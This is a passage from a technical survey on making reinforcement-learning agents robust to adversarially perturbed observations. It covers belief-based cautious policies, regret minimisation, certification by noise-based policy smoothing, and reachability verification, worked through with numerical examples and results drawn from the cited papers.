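CARRL, the defence from the third section, applies the same cautious rule to every state within ε of the latest observation. Sun and Zheng's belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning can rule out some of those states, and also uses the rule during training.

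The belief update has two parts. After taking action a, the agent replaces M with every state it could have reached:

M′ = {s′ : p(s′|s, a) > 0 for some s in M}

When the next observation arrives, the agent keeps only the states in M′ that could have produced it. Suppose the car's GPS reports 0 and may be off by 30 centimetres, so M is [−0.3, 0.3] in metres. The car steers 10 centimetres to the right, which makes M′ = [−0.2, 0.4]. If the GPS now reports −0.1, the car must be in [−0.4, 0.2], which overlaps M′ only in [−0.2, 0.2]. The range of possible positions has shrunk from 60 centimetres to 40. A careful attacker would have reported 0.1 instead, which matches the car's movement and leaves every position in M′ possible.

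The update relies on the dynamics, here s′ = s + a. The agent must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If rare gusts could blow the car to any position on the road, M′ would always be the whole road and the history would be useless.

Exact sets are impractical in large environments, so Sun and Zheng train a recurrent network to produce a few guesses about the true state. The network learns about the dynamics from sample runs in the real environment with a random agent and a random attacker, and nothing guarantees that its guesses include the true state. Sun and Zheng leave open how an attacker might exploit or manipulate the belief.

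### Learned values or a cautious rule?

Sun and Zheng's agent is cautious both when it learns its values and when it acts. If the protection came from the learned values, the agent could drop the belief after training and take the action with the highest value, which is much faster. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this by separating caution in learning from caution in acting.

One set of agents learned with Sun and Zheng's cautious target. Another set gathered data in the same cautious way, under attack, but learned with the ordinary Q-learning target. Both sets of learned values were then run with the cautious rule and with the ordinary greedy rule for choosing actions.

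The main test used a 5-by-5 grid where each step costs 1, a gold cell pays 10 and a bomb costs 10. Runs ended after at most 1,000 steps, and the attacker could report the true cell or a neighbour. The researchers repeated training 500 times and tested every agent against 21 learned attackers, six of which could see the agent's belief. The last column averages each agent's lowest result, counting the runs without an attacker too:

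| Learning target | Rule at run time | No attacker | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning, no attacks in training | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Cautious | Cautious | −687 | −744 |
| Cautious | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Ordinary, trained under attack | Cautious | −732 | −848 |
| Ordinary, trained under attack | Greedy | 7 | −950 |

Switching from the greedy to the cautious rule improved the lowest result for 90% of the agents with cautious values and 76% of those with ordinary values. Among agents that used the cautious rule, cautious values did better than ordinary values in 65% of cases. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that the run-time rule provides most of the protection. The averages support this less clearly, because the cautious rule added 102 points for agents with ordinary values and cautious values then added another 104. Cautious values didn't help with the greedy rule.

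The cautious agents also did poorly without an attacker, and about 70% of those runs hit the 1,000-step limit. Their beliefs still contained between three and four cells on average. On a map this small, some of those cells are often next to the bomb, so the agents rarely approached the gold. The results on this grid therefore mostly show differences between agents that all perform poorly.

A continuous version of the grid gives better evidence. Over ten repetitions, fully cautious agents had an average return of 3.7 without an attacker and 2.0 under a search attack tailored to their rule, while the average for standard agents fell from 4.1 to −20.8. In five of the repetitions, the researchers also tested each set of learned values with both rules. Under the search attack, agents using values learned with the cautious target got 0.8 with the cautious rule and −15.4 with the greedy rule. Agents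 using ordinary values got 1.9 and −17.0, so the cautious target had no measurable benefit here.

Agents that considered every position the attack budget allowed, instead of using past observations to track a belief, scored −26.0 under the search attack, worse than standard agents. Sun and Zheng had found a similar gap on their own grid, where the full method scored 176 and the version without a belief scored −71.

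In *Cartpole*, Venkatesh and colleagues applied the cautious rule to standard networks that had never trained under attack. Under random noise, these networks scored 291 out of 500 with the greedy rule and the full 500 with the cautious rule. However, the learned attackers rarely ended an episode, so their failure is weak evidence about the worst case. When the researchers doubled the budget and gave the pole's sensors a constant bias, the score fell to 140 in the two repetitions they ran.

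For both the continuous grid and *Cartpole*, the researchers computed the belief from the true equations of motion, which guarantees that it contains the true state. When the attacker could alter the cart's position but not its velocity, the equations narrowed the range of possible positions from 0.10 to about 0.009. An attempt to use a learned belief in *Cartpole* failed, with agents averaging a return of 132 without an attacker and 11 against trained attackers. One failed attempt doesn't show that learned beliefs can't work, but the successful agents had a model of the dynamics that the policy network doesn't contain.

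The experiments also address Sun and Zheng's open question. On the small grid, fully cautious agents averaged −159 against attackers trained to beat their rule without seeing the belief, and −435 against attackers that could see it. The learned attackers in the other two environments couldn't see the belief, so the agents there may be less robust than their results suggest. Cautious decisions took between 2.3 and 34 times as long as greedy ones, though never much more than a millisecond.

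### Minimising regret instead

Belaire and colleagues consider such worst-case rules too conservative. They propose minimising regret, the agent's value without an attack minus its value under attack. An agent that ignores its observations has zero regret however badly it performs, so one of their methods weighs regret against ordinary value.

Exact regret is hard to optimise, so they use an approximation. For an observation z and the set N(z) of true states that could lie behind it, the approximate regret is

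δ(z) = R(z, π(z)) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, π(z)) + γ E[δ(z′)]

The first two terms compare the immediate reward the agent expects with the lowest one it might get. The next observation z′ is drawn as if z had been true, so the formula leaves out later harm. Suppose both buttons on the fuse machine give a reward of 1 while the fuse is intact, but the wrong button still blows it. An attacker who can make the lamp look either colour reduces the return from 100 to 1. Yet the approximate regret is 0, provided the agent can always tell when the fuse has blown.

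The method may work better where danger soon affects the rewards, as in driving. In a simulated highway task, trained attackers cut a standard DQN agent's score from 24.9 to 3.7, while the three regret-based agents lost between 0.4 and 2.2 points. The regret-based agents also did well on simulated robots, but the attacks there were MAD and projected gradient descent, which don't account for later steps.

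Another highway result shows that how often an attack changes an agent's action can be a poor measure of the harm it does. Belaire and colleagues used an attack that acts only at selected moments. Against an agent trained with RADIAL, the method from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, it changed the action in 5% of attempts, but the agent's score fell from about 22 to 4.2. A regret-based agent changed its action in 60% of attempts and still scored 20.1, apparently because it had kept to situations where a wrong action did little harm.

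### Restricting the attacker

Another response to the missing best policy is to change the rules of the game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, let the attacker show only states that have the same optimal action as the true one:

B*(s) = {ŝ in B(s) : argmax over a of Q*(ŝ, a) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a)}

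Here Q* gives the action values of the best policy in the environment without an attacker. Under the restriction, that policy takes an optimal action whatever state the attacker shows, so the attack doesn't lower its return. No policy can earn more under attack than the best policy earns without an attacker, so this policy is also the best one under attack, from every state. It is deterministic and needs no memory. In the three-state example, the restriction would stop the attacker from showing S₂ in S₁, and the policy that is best without an attacker would still earn a return of 100.

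Trained networks can still fail under this restriction because they only approximate Q*. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training reduces the average error, while an attacker looks for the observation where the error is largest. A network that is accurate almost everywhere in B*(s) may still rank the wrong action first at one point. Li and colleagues therefore train agents to reduce an estimate of the largest error, the "infinity measurement error" in their paper's title.

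They argue that the restriction excludes very little because, in complex tasks, an attacker can make only a tiny share of the state space look like states with a different optimal action, and common attacks usually leave the optimal action unchanged. This is plausible for faint noise on a Pong image, which doesn't alter where the ball is.

But a real attacker has no reason to obey the restriction. It can wait for the exceptional states or steer the agent towards them, and some tasks keep the agent near them anyway. For example, a balanced pole stays close to the point where the best push switches from left to right. On the continuous grid of Venkatesh and colleagues, a standard gradient attack changed the agent's preferred action in 28% of the states it visited, although some of those changes may reflect errors in the network. The realistic image attacks in the previous section can change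 what the picture shows, which the restriction is meant to rule out. An evaluator also can't check from the policy network whether an attack obeys the restriction, because that requires Q*, which depends on the environment's dynamics and rewards.

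## What can be certified from sampled runs of the policy?

Attacking an agent gives an upper bound on its worst-case return. An evaluator who can run the policy in its environment can also prove a lower bound, without a model of the dynamics or any attacks. This requires a small change to the agent, which has to add random noise to its observations.

### Adding noise to every observation

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a method called policy smoothing. At each step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the observation it receives, whether or not an attacker has altered it, and feeds the result to its policy network.

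The attacker has a total budget τ for the whole run. If δₜ is the change the attacker makes to the observation at step t, and ‖δₜ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of that change, then

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ τ

The attacker can use the budget all at once or spread it out. It can also decide as it goes, based on everything that has happened so far, including the noise the agent drew at earlier steps.

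The evaluator chooses a target for the return and runs the noisy agent many times with no attacker, counting how often the return reaches the target. If this happens with probability p, then under any attack within the budget it still happens with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If τ equals σ, subtracting 1 leaves 0.645, and Φ(0.645) is 0.74. An agent that reaches the target in 95% of ordinary runs therefore reaches it in at least 74% of attacked runs.

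### Why the dynamics cancel

The simplest case is a single observation with one coordinate. The noise is centred on 0 without an attack and on τ with one. The evaluator knows that a share p of the noise draws leads to success, but not which draws. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst case is that the successes are the draws with the lowest ratio of probability density with the attack to density without it. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, this ratio rises from left to right, so the worst-case successes are all the draws below some cut-off. The cut-off has to be σΦ⁻¹(p) for the successes to have probability p without an attack. With the attack, the probability of a draw below this cut-off is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ).

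The probability density of a whole run is a product of factors. Some describe how the environment and the agent respond, and the others describe the noise. An attack changes only the noise factors, because the agent and the environment respond to a given noisy observation in the same way whether chance or an attacker produced it. The dynamics, whatever they are, therefore cancel in the ratio of the densities with and without the attack. The proof also covers non-Markov environments and agents with memory.

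The agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has drawn, and the attacker can use this to choose its next change, so over the whole run the attacked noise is no longer a Gaussian shifted by a fixed amount. Kumar and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from the end of the run. Given everything up to a late step, the attacker's remaining budget is known. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the length of the remaining shift matters. Splitting this shift over two steps can do no more damage than making it all at the earlier one. Repeating the argument moves the entire budget to the first coordinate of the first observation, where the calculation for a single observation applies.

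A large early push is the worst case over all agents and environments with the same p, but it need not be the best attack on a real agent. Kumar and colleagues attain this worst case in a one-step game where the agent takes the rewarded action whenever the first coordinate of its noisy observation falls below a cut-off. So nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the agent or the environment.

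### How noise separates the two machines

An agent that never makes a wrong press produces the same logs on the plain machine and the fuse machine. Adding noise makes the agent try the wrong presses that an attacker could induce, so the logs can differ.

Suppose the camera reports the lamp as a number, −1 for red and +1 for blue, and the agent acts on the sign. With σ = 1/3, the noise flips the sign about once in 740 steps. The target is 90 correct presses in a run of 100 steps. On the plain machine, practically every run reaches it. On the fuse machine, the agent has to get the first 90 presses right, which happens in 89% of runs. Against an attacker with τ = 1/3, the formula guarantees that at least 58% of runs on the fuse machine reach the target. On the plain machine, 10,000 sampled runs without a failure are enough to guarantee over 99% against the same attacker.

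The bound for the fuse machine is valid but loose. The attacker's best plan is to spread its budget evenly over the first 90 steps, which lowers the frequency only from 89% to 84%. The bound is 26 points lower still, because the formula must also hold for combinations of agent and environment where the same budget can do more damage.

### Results on complete tasks

To bound the expected return, the evaluator applies the formula to every possible target. When returns can't be negative, the expected return is the area under the curve of the probability of reaching each target. The formula lowers this curve, and the area under the lowered curve is a lower bound on the expected return under attack. With a standard margin for sampling error, the bound holds at a stated level of confidence.

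Kumar and colleagues trained agents with the same kind of noise and computed such bounds from 10,000 runs per agent at 95% confidence. In *Cartpole* and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the certified return of the noisy agents was higher than the measured return of ordinary agents under attack. Noise is therefore a defence in these tasks, as well as a way to prove bounds. The researchers also certified agents in *Mountain Car*, a task with continuous actions in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill.

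Attacks on the noisy agents did much less damage than the certificates allowed for. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak. Noisy agents are hard to attack because an attacker can't know in advance which noise the agent will draw.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points. The formula allows for environments where one false observation ruins all later rewards, as on the fuse machine. A full game of Pong is closer to the plain machine, since losing one point has little effect on the next. The attacker needs a larger budget to do the same relative damage over many points, but the agent can't tolerate more noise just because the game is longer.

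Certification takes much less time than training attackers. A run of one-point Pong took less than half a second, so 10,000 runs take little more than an hour. A physical robot at 20 steps per second could complete 10,000 runs of 100 steps in about 14 hours, not counting resets. Training thousands of attackers for one agent, as Andam and colleagues did, would take the same robot years.

### Per-step budgets and total budgets

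Most of the attackers in earlier sections had a budget ε that renewed at every step. Over H steps, changes of length ε add up to a total of ε√H, so an evaluator can cover such an attacker by setting τ = ε√H. The guarantee then shrinks as the run gets longer. The table shows what remains with ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.2:

| Length of run | Total budget τ | τ/σ | Guarantee if p = 0.95 | Guarantee after 10,000 runs without a failure |
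|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 0.2 | 1 | 74% | 99% |
| 64 steps | 0.4 | 2 | 36% | 92% |
| 144 steps | 0.6 | 3 | 9% | 67% |
| 400 steps | 1.0 | 5 | 0.04% | 6% |
| 1,000 steps | 1.58 | 7.9 | 0.00000002% | 0.0004% |

The last column is based on 10,000 successes in a row, which establish with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.9997. Even if the agent never failed, the evaluator would need more than two quadrillion runs to guarantee a 50% chance of success over the 1,000 steps in the bottom row. The evaluator could instead raise σ to 1.58, which is eight times as much noise. That would bring the guarantee back to 74% if the agent still succeeded in 95% of its runs.

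The problem is worse for images, because the usual attack budget limits the change to each pixel separately. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 1/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of 84/255, or 0.33. Over the 250 steps that Kumar and colleagues allowed for Freeway, the combined change has a length of 0.33 × √250, or 5.2. A σ of that size would mean noise with a standard deviation about five times the difference between black and white.

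Some of this loss comes from replacing the per-step attacker with a stronger one, limited only by a total budget. On the road with a metre of clearance, false readings of up to 30 centimetres per step never make the car crash. Over 100 steps, they correspond to a total budget of 3 metres. An attacker with that budget could use it all on one reading, report the car 3 metres too far left, and make it steer 1.5 metres to the right into the wall. A valid guarantee against the total-budget attacker therefore cannot show that the car is safe from the per-step attacker.

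In other environments, small, steady changes do add up this way. Suppose the agent's action equals its noisy reading, the true reading is always 0, and a run succeeds if the sum of the actions is below a limit at the end. An attack that adds ε to every reading shifts the sum by Hε, while the noise gives the sum a standard deviation of only σ√H. The ratio of the two is ε√H/σ, as in the formula, so no proof can remove the factor √H for every environment.

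The global method in CROP uses the same conversion. If ε√H equals σ, it guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return in noisy runs without an attack. Wu and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't cover attackers who adapt during the run, but Kumar and colleagues prove the same formula for adaptive attackers. CROP's bound on the mean return is much looser. At ε√H = σ, it subtracts about 80% of the range of possible returns, and Wu and colleagues consider it too loose for practical use.

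### Searching over the actions an attacker could induce

CROP's local method avoids the factor √H by tracking which actions the attacker can change. It works for agents that score a few discrete actions. At each step, the agent makes 10,000 noisy copies of its observation, averages the network's scores over them, and takes the action with the highest average. Averages of this kind can't change abruptly as the observation changes. For each alternative action, Wu and colleagues can therefore compute a radius within which no false observation makes the agent choose it:

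r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the average scores of the preferred action and the alternative, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the radius is about half of σ.

The search starts from one initial state. In states where ε is smaller than every radius, the agent's action is certain and the search follows it. In other states, the search tries the preferred action and each alternative the attacker might induce, returning to the saved state before each attempt. The lowest return on any branch is a lower bound on the return under attack. The search then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and explores the new branches. On the fuse machine, the search would include a branch where the agent presses the wrong button and the rewards stop.

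This method needs a resettable simulator, the level of access that lets it return the environment to an earlier state, which ordinary runs don't allow. The environment must also be deterministic, because the method tries each action only once and could otherwise miss some outcomes. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the run, so Wu and colleagues searched only the first 200 steps of Atari games and ten steps of *Cartpole* and a highway driving task.

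Within these limits, the certified return equalled, over a wide range of budgets, the return under a gradient attack from the same starting state. The attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case return and the search gives a lower bound, so where the two are equal they determine it exactly, subject to the statistical confidence of the radii.

The certificates depended on the game as well as the training method. Every training method that Wu and colleagues tested on both Atari games had much higher certificates on Freeway than on Pong. On Pong, the search proved a return above zero only for small budgets and little noise. Agents trained with RADIAL did best on Freeway, and SA-DQN agents trained with certified bounds did best on Pong.

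Each estimated radius holds with 95% confidence, and Wu and colleagues calculate the combined confidence by multiplying these probabilities over all the states where the attacker might change an observation. With 14 such states, the combined confidence is below 50%, and with 100 it is below 1%. An evaluator can raise it by requiring more confidence in each radius, which makes the radii somewhat smaller.

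### Getting more from the same runs

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate targets with a single optimisation. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 recorded returns, all with equal weight. An attacker makes bad runs more common and good runs rarer, which amounts to changing the weights. The attacker's budget limits how far the weights can move, and the lowest weighted average within that limit is a lower bound on the expected return under attack. Finding this bound requires optimising over only two numbers. *ReCePS* can also certify agents against an attacker who replaces a limited number of actions.

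With 10,000 runs and 99% confidence, ReCePS gave higher bounds than Kumar and colleagues' method. The improvement was clearest on Freeway and shrank as the noise increased.

This improvement is puzzling, because the earlier bound on expected return is already the best possible when the distribution of returns is known. In a one-step game where the return falls steadily as the first noisy reading rises, a single attack attains the bound for every target at once. ReCePS uses the same returns, so any valid gain must come from how it handles a limited sample. One step of the calculation looks risky because it involves the lowest return a run can have, and the algorithm has only sampled returns. If it uses the lowest sampled return instead, the bound will not account for failures that are too rare to appear in the sample but that an attacker could make common.

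Mu and colleagues simplify their analysis by putting the attacker's whole budget into the first observation. A theorem by Kumar and colleagues justifies this step, even though nearly every realistic attack takes a different form. They proved that no adaptive attacker with the same total budget can lower the probability of any outcome further than the formula allows.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, make the same simplification and extend ReCePS to evaluators who care about bad runs more than the average shows. They bound the exponential utility of the return G:

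(1/β) log E[exp(βG)], with β < 0

A more negative β gives more weight to bad runs. An agent that gets a return of 10 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth has an expected return of 9, but its utility at β = −0.6 is 3.8. The utility never exceeds the expected return, so a lower bound on the utility is also a lower bound on the expected return.

Both papers also certify agents against a budget on the sum of the absolute changes, known as an ℓ₁ budget, by bounding the total variation distance between attacked and ordinary runs. Li and colleagues show that this distance is at most 2Φ(τ/2σ) − 1. (The version printed by Mu and colleagues has misplaced terms and isn't zero when τ is 0.) At τ = σ the distance is at most 0.38, so an agent that succeeds in 95% of ordinary runs is guaranteed to succeed in at least 57% of attacked ones. The Euclidean length of a change is never more than the sum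 of its absolute values, so the ordinary formula covers the same attacker, and it guarantees 74%.

### Training for a better certificate

Noisy agents usually train with the same noise they will add later. This teaches them to cope with the noise but doesn't directly raise the certificate. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) observe in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that the certified return of such agents quickly falls to zero as the attacker's budget grows.

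CAMP is a training method for agents with discrete actions. It adds a penalty when the agent's two highest action values are too close, since a wider gap makes it harder for noise or an attacker to change the agent's choice. Adding this penalty directly to Q-learning made the network overestimate action values, so CAMP trains two networks. A reference network learns action values in the usual way, and the network that the agent will use learns to imitate the reference network's choices while widening the gap.

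Wang and colleagues report that their training method achieves up to twice the certified expected return of earlier methods. They compute the certificate with ordinary policy smoothing after training, so it would remain valid even if the reasoning behind the training method were wrong.

Li and colleagues trained agents to avoid risk in *Cartpole*, a simulated moon landing, and a task with a machine that wears out and needs repairs. These agents generally had higher certified returns than agents trained to maximise the average return, even when the evaluator cared only about the average. In the moon landing, certified returns rose as β was lowered from −0.3 to −0.7, which made the agents more cautious, but fell at −0.8 because the agents had become too cautious.

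The repair task suggests a reason. A repair costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 after one. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a somewhat inaccurate reading is less likely to change its decision. An agent that is too cautious spends money on repairs the machine doesn't need.

Li and colleagues found the largest benefit at large budgets, where the evidence is weakest. In the moon-landing task, σ was 0.05 and the attacker's budget went up to 1, which is 20 times σ. At five times σ, even an agent that never failed in 10,000 runs can be guaranteed to succeed only 6% of the time, so the differences at small budgets are more informative.

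### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the noisy agent, so removing the noise after testing would void the certificate. Even when nobody attacks, the noise lowers the average on the fuse machine from 100 correct presses per run to about 93. The agent must draw its noise after the attacker chooses the false observation, and from a source the attacker can't predict, because an attacker who knew the next draw could cancel it or add to it.

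A confidence of 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole procedure many times, at most one certificate in twenty would be too high. This holds for a certificate the evaluator planned in advance. If someone certifies twenty agents at this level and publishes the best result, the chance that at least one of the twenty certificates is too high could be as much as 64%. Trying many values of σ on the same runs causes the same problem, so it is safer to choose σ first and then certify the agent on fresh runs.

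The runs must also come from the environment and starting states in which the agent will work. The dynamics cancel in the proof only because they are the same with and without the attacker. If the evaluator tests a car on dry roads, the value of p applies to dry roads, and the guarantee computed from it doesn't cover icy ones. Similarly, runs in a simulator certify only the simulated robot, and extending the guarantee to the real robot requires a bound on how much the two differ.

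## What does a trusted model of the dynamics add, and what if the model is wrong?

The certificates in the previous section hold for any dynamics, but they apply only to an agent that adds noise to its observations, and they weaken quickly when the attacker's budget renews at every step. An evaluator with a full model doesn't need the agent to add noise or the attacker to have a total budget. If the environment is small enough, the evaluator can solve the attacker's Bellman equation.

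### Solving a finite model

As in the three-state example, the evaluator starts from a guess at every state's value and applies the equation repeatedly in sweeps, each of which is one pass over all the states. In each state s, it computes the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state for every action. It then averages these numbers for each observation in B(s), weighting them by the policy's action probabilities under that observation, and keeps the lowest average as the new value of s.

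With N states, A actions, K possible next states per action and M observations in each set B(s), a sweep takes about NA(K + M) multiplications. For 10,000 states, 5 actions, 10 next states and 25 observations, this comes to 1.75 million. The policy network needs to run only once per observation, before the first sweep.

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a guess of 100 everywhere is off by at most 100, and 917 sweeps bring the error below 0.01. In the example, this takes 1.6 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. At γ = 0.999, the same reduction takes about ten times as many sweeps. Grand-Clément notes that the computation needed by most algorithms for discounted MDPs scales with 1/(1 − γ).

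Running the computation twice, once starting from 100 everywhere and once from 0, gives proven bounds on the true values after every sweep, so an evaluator can stop early. Raising the guesses can never lower the right-hand side, so the first run stays above the true values and the second stays below them.

### How much observation error can a policy tolerate?

Often nobody knows how strong the attacker will be. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the largest loss of return a designer would accept and computes the largest observation error δ that keeps the loss within that limit.

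Their environments are partially observable, so the model gives a probability for each observation. The error δ limits how far each of these probabilities may move, whereas ε is a distance between readings. If a sensor normally reads the texture of sand correctly 99% of the time, δ = 0.1 lets that fall to 89%. The error can't produce observations that the original model rules out, so δ has no effect if the model's sensors are perfect. To cover an attacker with a set B(s), the evaluator would have to give every reading in B(s) a small positive probability in the original model. At δ = 1, the attacker could then show any of them with certainty.

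The policies are controllers with a finite number of nodes, like the eight-node controller in the grid world. Kraske and colleagues call errors sticky if the altered probabilities depend only on the state and action, and non-sticky if they may also depend on the history of the run.

One of their examples is a rover that must decide whether to cross a patch of sand. It can cross large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but it gets stuck in the other two kinds. The controller measures grain size, then texture. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover should stay out. If the controller has read the size correctly, an attacker wants it to misread the texture as smooth. If it has misread the size as small, the attacker wants it to read the texture correctly, because the rover will then enter the sand. A history-dependent attacker can do both. A fixed error makes the texture reading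 wrong equally often in either case, which sometimes keeps the rover out of the sand.

In this example the difference is small. With δ = 0.1, the worst-case value is 0.852 for fixed errors and 0.847 for history-dependent ones. If the designer accepts a 10% loss, the policy tolerates δ = 0.108 for fixed errors and 0.101 for history-dependent ones. For a policy that reacts only to its latest observation, the two values would be equal over an infinite discounted horizon, because the most damaging error wouldn't depend on the node.

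History-dependent errors are easier to analyse, even though they give the attacker more freedom. Kraske and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to know only the current node, not the whole history, and can choose the most harmful probabilities separately for each pair of true state and node. They split each step into a move of the environment, with known probabilities, and an observation, with probabilities that may vary by δ. Treating the two as one would let the attacker pick combinations that no valid set of observation probabilities produces. The resulting problem is equivalent to a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

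With fixed errors, the same unknown probability affects many nodes, and a change that does harm at one node may help at another. The worst-case errors therefore can't be chosen independently at each node, as in a robust MDP without s-rectangularity. Kraske and colleagues show that solving this version is NP-hard and takes at most exponential time in the number of uncertain probabilities.

In both cases, a larger δ never raises the worst-case value, so the program can find the largest acceptable δ by repeatedly halving an interval. Locating it to within one ten-millionth takes 24 halvings. The table gives run times for two standard test problems. In RockSample, a rover with a noisy sensor looks for valuable rocks on a grid. In Tiger, an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger.

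| Problem | States | Controller nodes | Time, history-dependent errors | Time, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 by 5 | 801 | 21 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| RockSample, 7 by 7 | 6,273 | 30 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| RockSample, 8 by 8 | 16,385 | 47 | 1,844 s | Not reported |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 16 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 26 | 0.013 s | Out of memory |

The fixed-error runs cover 35 steps and the other RockSample runs have no time limit, so their times are only roughly comparable. Still, the largest RockSample problem, with about 1.5 million combined states, takes half an hour to solve with history-dependent errors, while the fixed-error method cannot solve a Tiger problem with 14 states. After simplification, the RockSample problems have only two uncertain probabilities that matter, whereas the six-step Tiger problem has ten.

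A value of δ that is safe against history-dependent errors is also safe against fixed ones. Kraske and colleagues report that the two answers are often very close, so the faster computation may lose little.

The tolerable error varies widely between environments. In Tiger, δ = 0.047 is enough to reduce the policy's value by 85%. In the 5-by-5 RockSample problem, the policy loses only 35% even at δ = 1, where the attacker fully controls which of the possible observations the agent receives.

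### Continuous states

Tables of values are impractical when the state consists of many real numbers. A grid with 100 points per coordinate needs a million cells for three coordinates, but 10²²² for the 111 numbers that the Ant agent observes. Even with a perfect model, finding the best false reading at a single state is hard, because the attacker must minimise a function that depends on the policy network, the dynamics and all later values. This function is usually non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a reading that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

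Reachability analysis avoids the search by bounding all the states an attacked run could enter. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Computing the exact set of possible next states is generally intractable with a neural controller, so a program computes a larger set guaranteed to contain it, then starts the next step from that larger set. If none of the sets contains a crash, no allowed attack can cause one within the time covered. For a lower bound on return, the evaluator can add the lowest discounted reward in each set.

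The analysis can also run backwards from the crash. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this for controllers whose estimate of the state may be wrong. They merge the sensor, the estimator and the fixed controller with the dynamics, so that the only inputs left are the estimation error and outside disturbances. The idea is the same as in the attacker's MDP. Their method works in continuous time, but a version with discrete steps is simpler. Let l(s) be the distance from s to the nearest failure state, and let f(s, a) be the next state. Starting from V_T = l at the final step T, the evaluator computes

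V_t(s) = min{ l(s), min over inducible a of V_{t+1}(f(s, a)) }

If V₀(s) is positive, no attack can cause a failure within T steps. For the car on the narrow bridge, V is already zero or negative everywhere two steps before the end.

Finding the inner minimum is the same non-convex search as before. Lin and colleagues solve it exactly for simple controllers, such as linear ones. For a neural controller, they use a network verifier to find a range that contains every command the attacker can induce, then minimise over that range. The range is a per-step certificate, and combining it with the dynamics gives a guarantee for the whole run. The guarantee is valid but can be pessimistic, because the range may include combinations of commands that no false reading produces.

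They apply the method to an aircraft that follows a taxiway centreline by camera and to a rover with a neural controller. The aircraft's state consists of only three numbers. *GUARDIAN* (2026) combines the same two ingredients for perception networks under attack, and adds a filter that overrides any controller command that would take the system out of the safe set.

High-dimensional systems remain difficult to verify. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reduces the computation needed by working forwards from the start and backwards from the specification. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch-and-bound, which divides a problem into smaller regions and bounds each one.

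### Why the bounds widen with the horizon

The car shows how bounds can grow even when the true danger doesn't. It starts in the centre of the road, and the attacker may shift each position reading by up to 0.3 metres. Suppose a simple program stores one range for the position and another for the steering. If the car is within r metres of the centre, its position reading is within r + 0.3 metres of the centre and its steering is within 0.5(r + 0.3). Adding the two ranges gives a new limit of 1.5r + 0.15 metres on the car's distance from the centre.

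This calculation includes cases where the car is far to the right and steers further right, although the steering rule nearly always turns it back from there. Substituting the rule first gives s′ = s − 0.5(s + e) = 0.5s − 0.5e, where e is the error in the reading, and the new limit is 0.5r + 0.15.

| Steps | True largest distance from the centre | Limit from separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
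| 2 | 0.23 m | 0.38 m |
| 3 | 0.26 m | 0.71 m |
| 4 | 0.28 m | 1.22 m |
| 10 | 0.30 m | 17.0 m |

With a metre of clearance, the simple program can't prove the car safe beyond three steps, even though the car is safe forever. Tracking how the steering depends on the position fixes this. The method is exact for the car because its rule is linear. A neural network is nonlinear, so any linear description of it has some error, and the errors can accumulate.

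*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) preserves these linear dependencies through both the network and the physics. Its largest example has six simulated quadrotors and 72 state variables. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, the position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. The computation took 0.2 seconds.

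The computed bounds were looser over longer horizons. For a neural controller flying one quadrotor, the computed set typically had 1.9 times the volume of the sampled set over the basic horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude the 42% of cases where the computed volume became infinite. Dividing the starting set into eight parts and bounding each one separately reduced this share to 24% and the ratio to 6.2.

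The uncertainty in these tests was mainly about the starting state. An observation attacker adds a new error at every step, so the bounds have to cover more error.

### How far a wrong model can move the answer

All of this assumes the model is right. Suppose the evaluator instead has a model m(s′|s, a) whose total variation distance from the true dynamics p(s′|s, a) is at most η for every state and action. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, depend only on s and a, and are known exactly.

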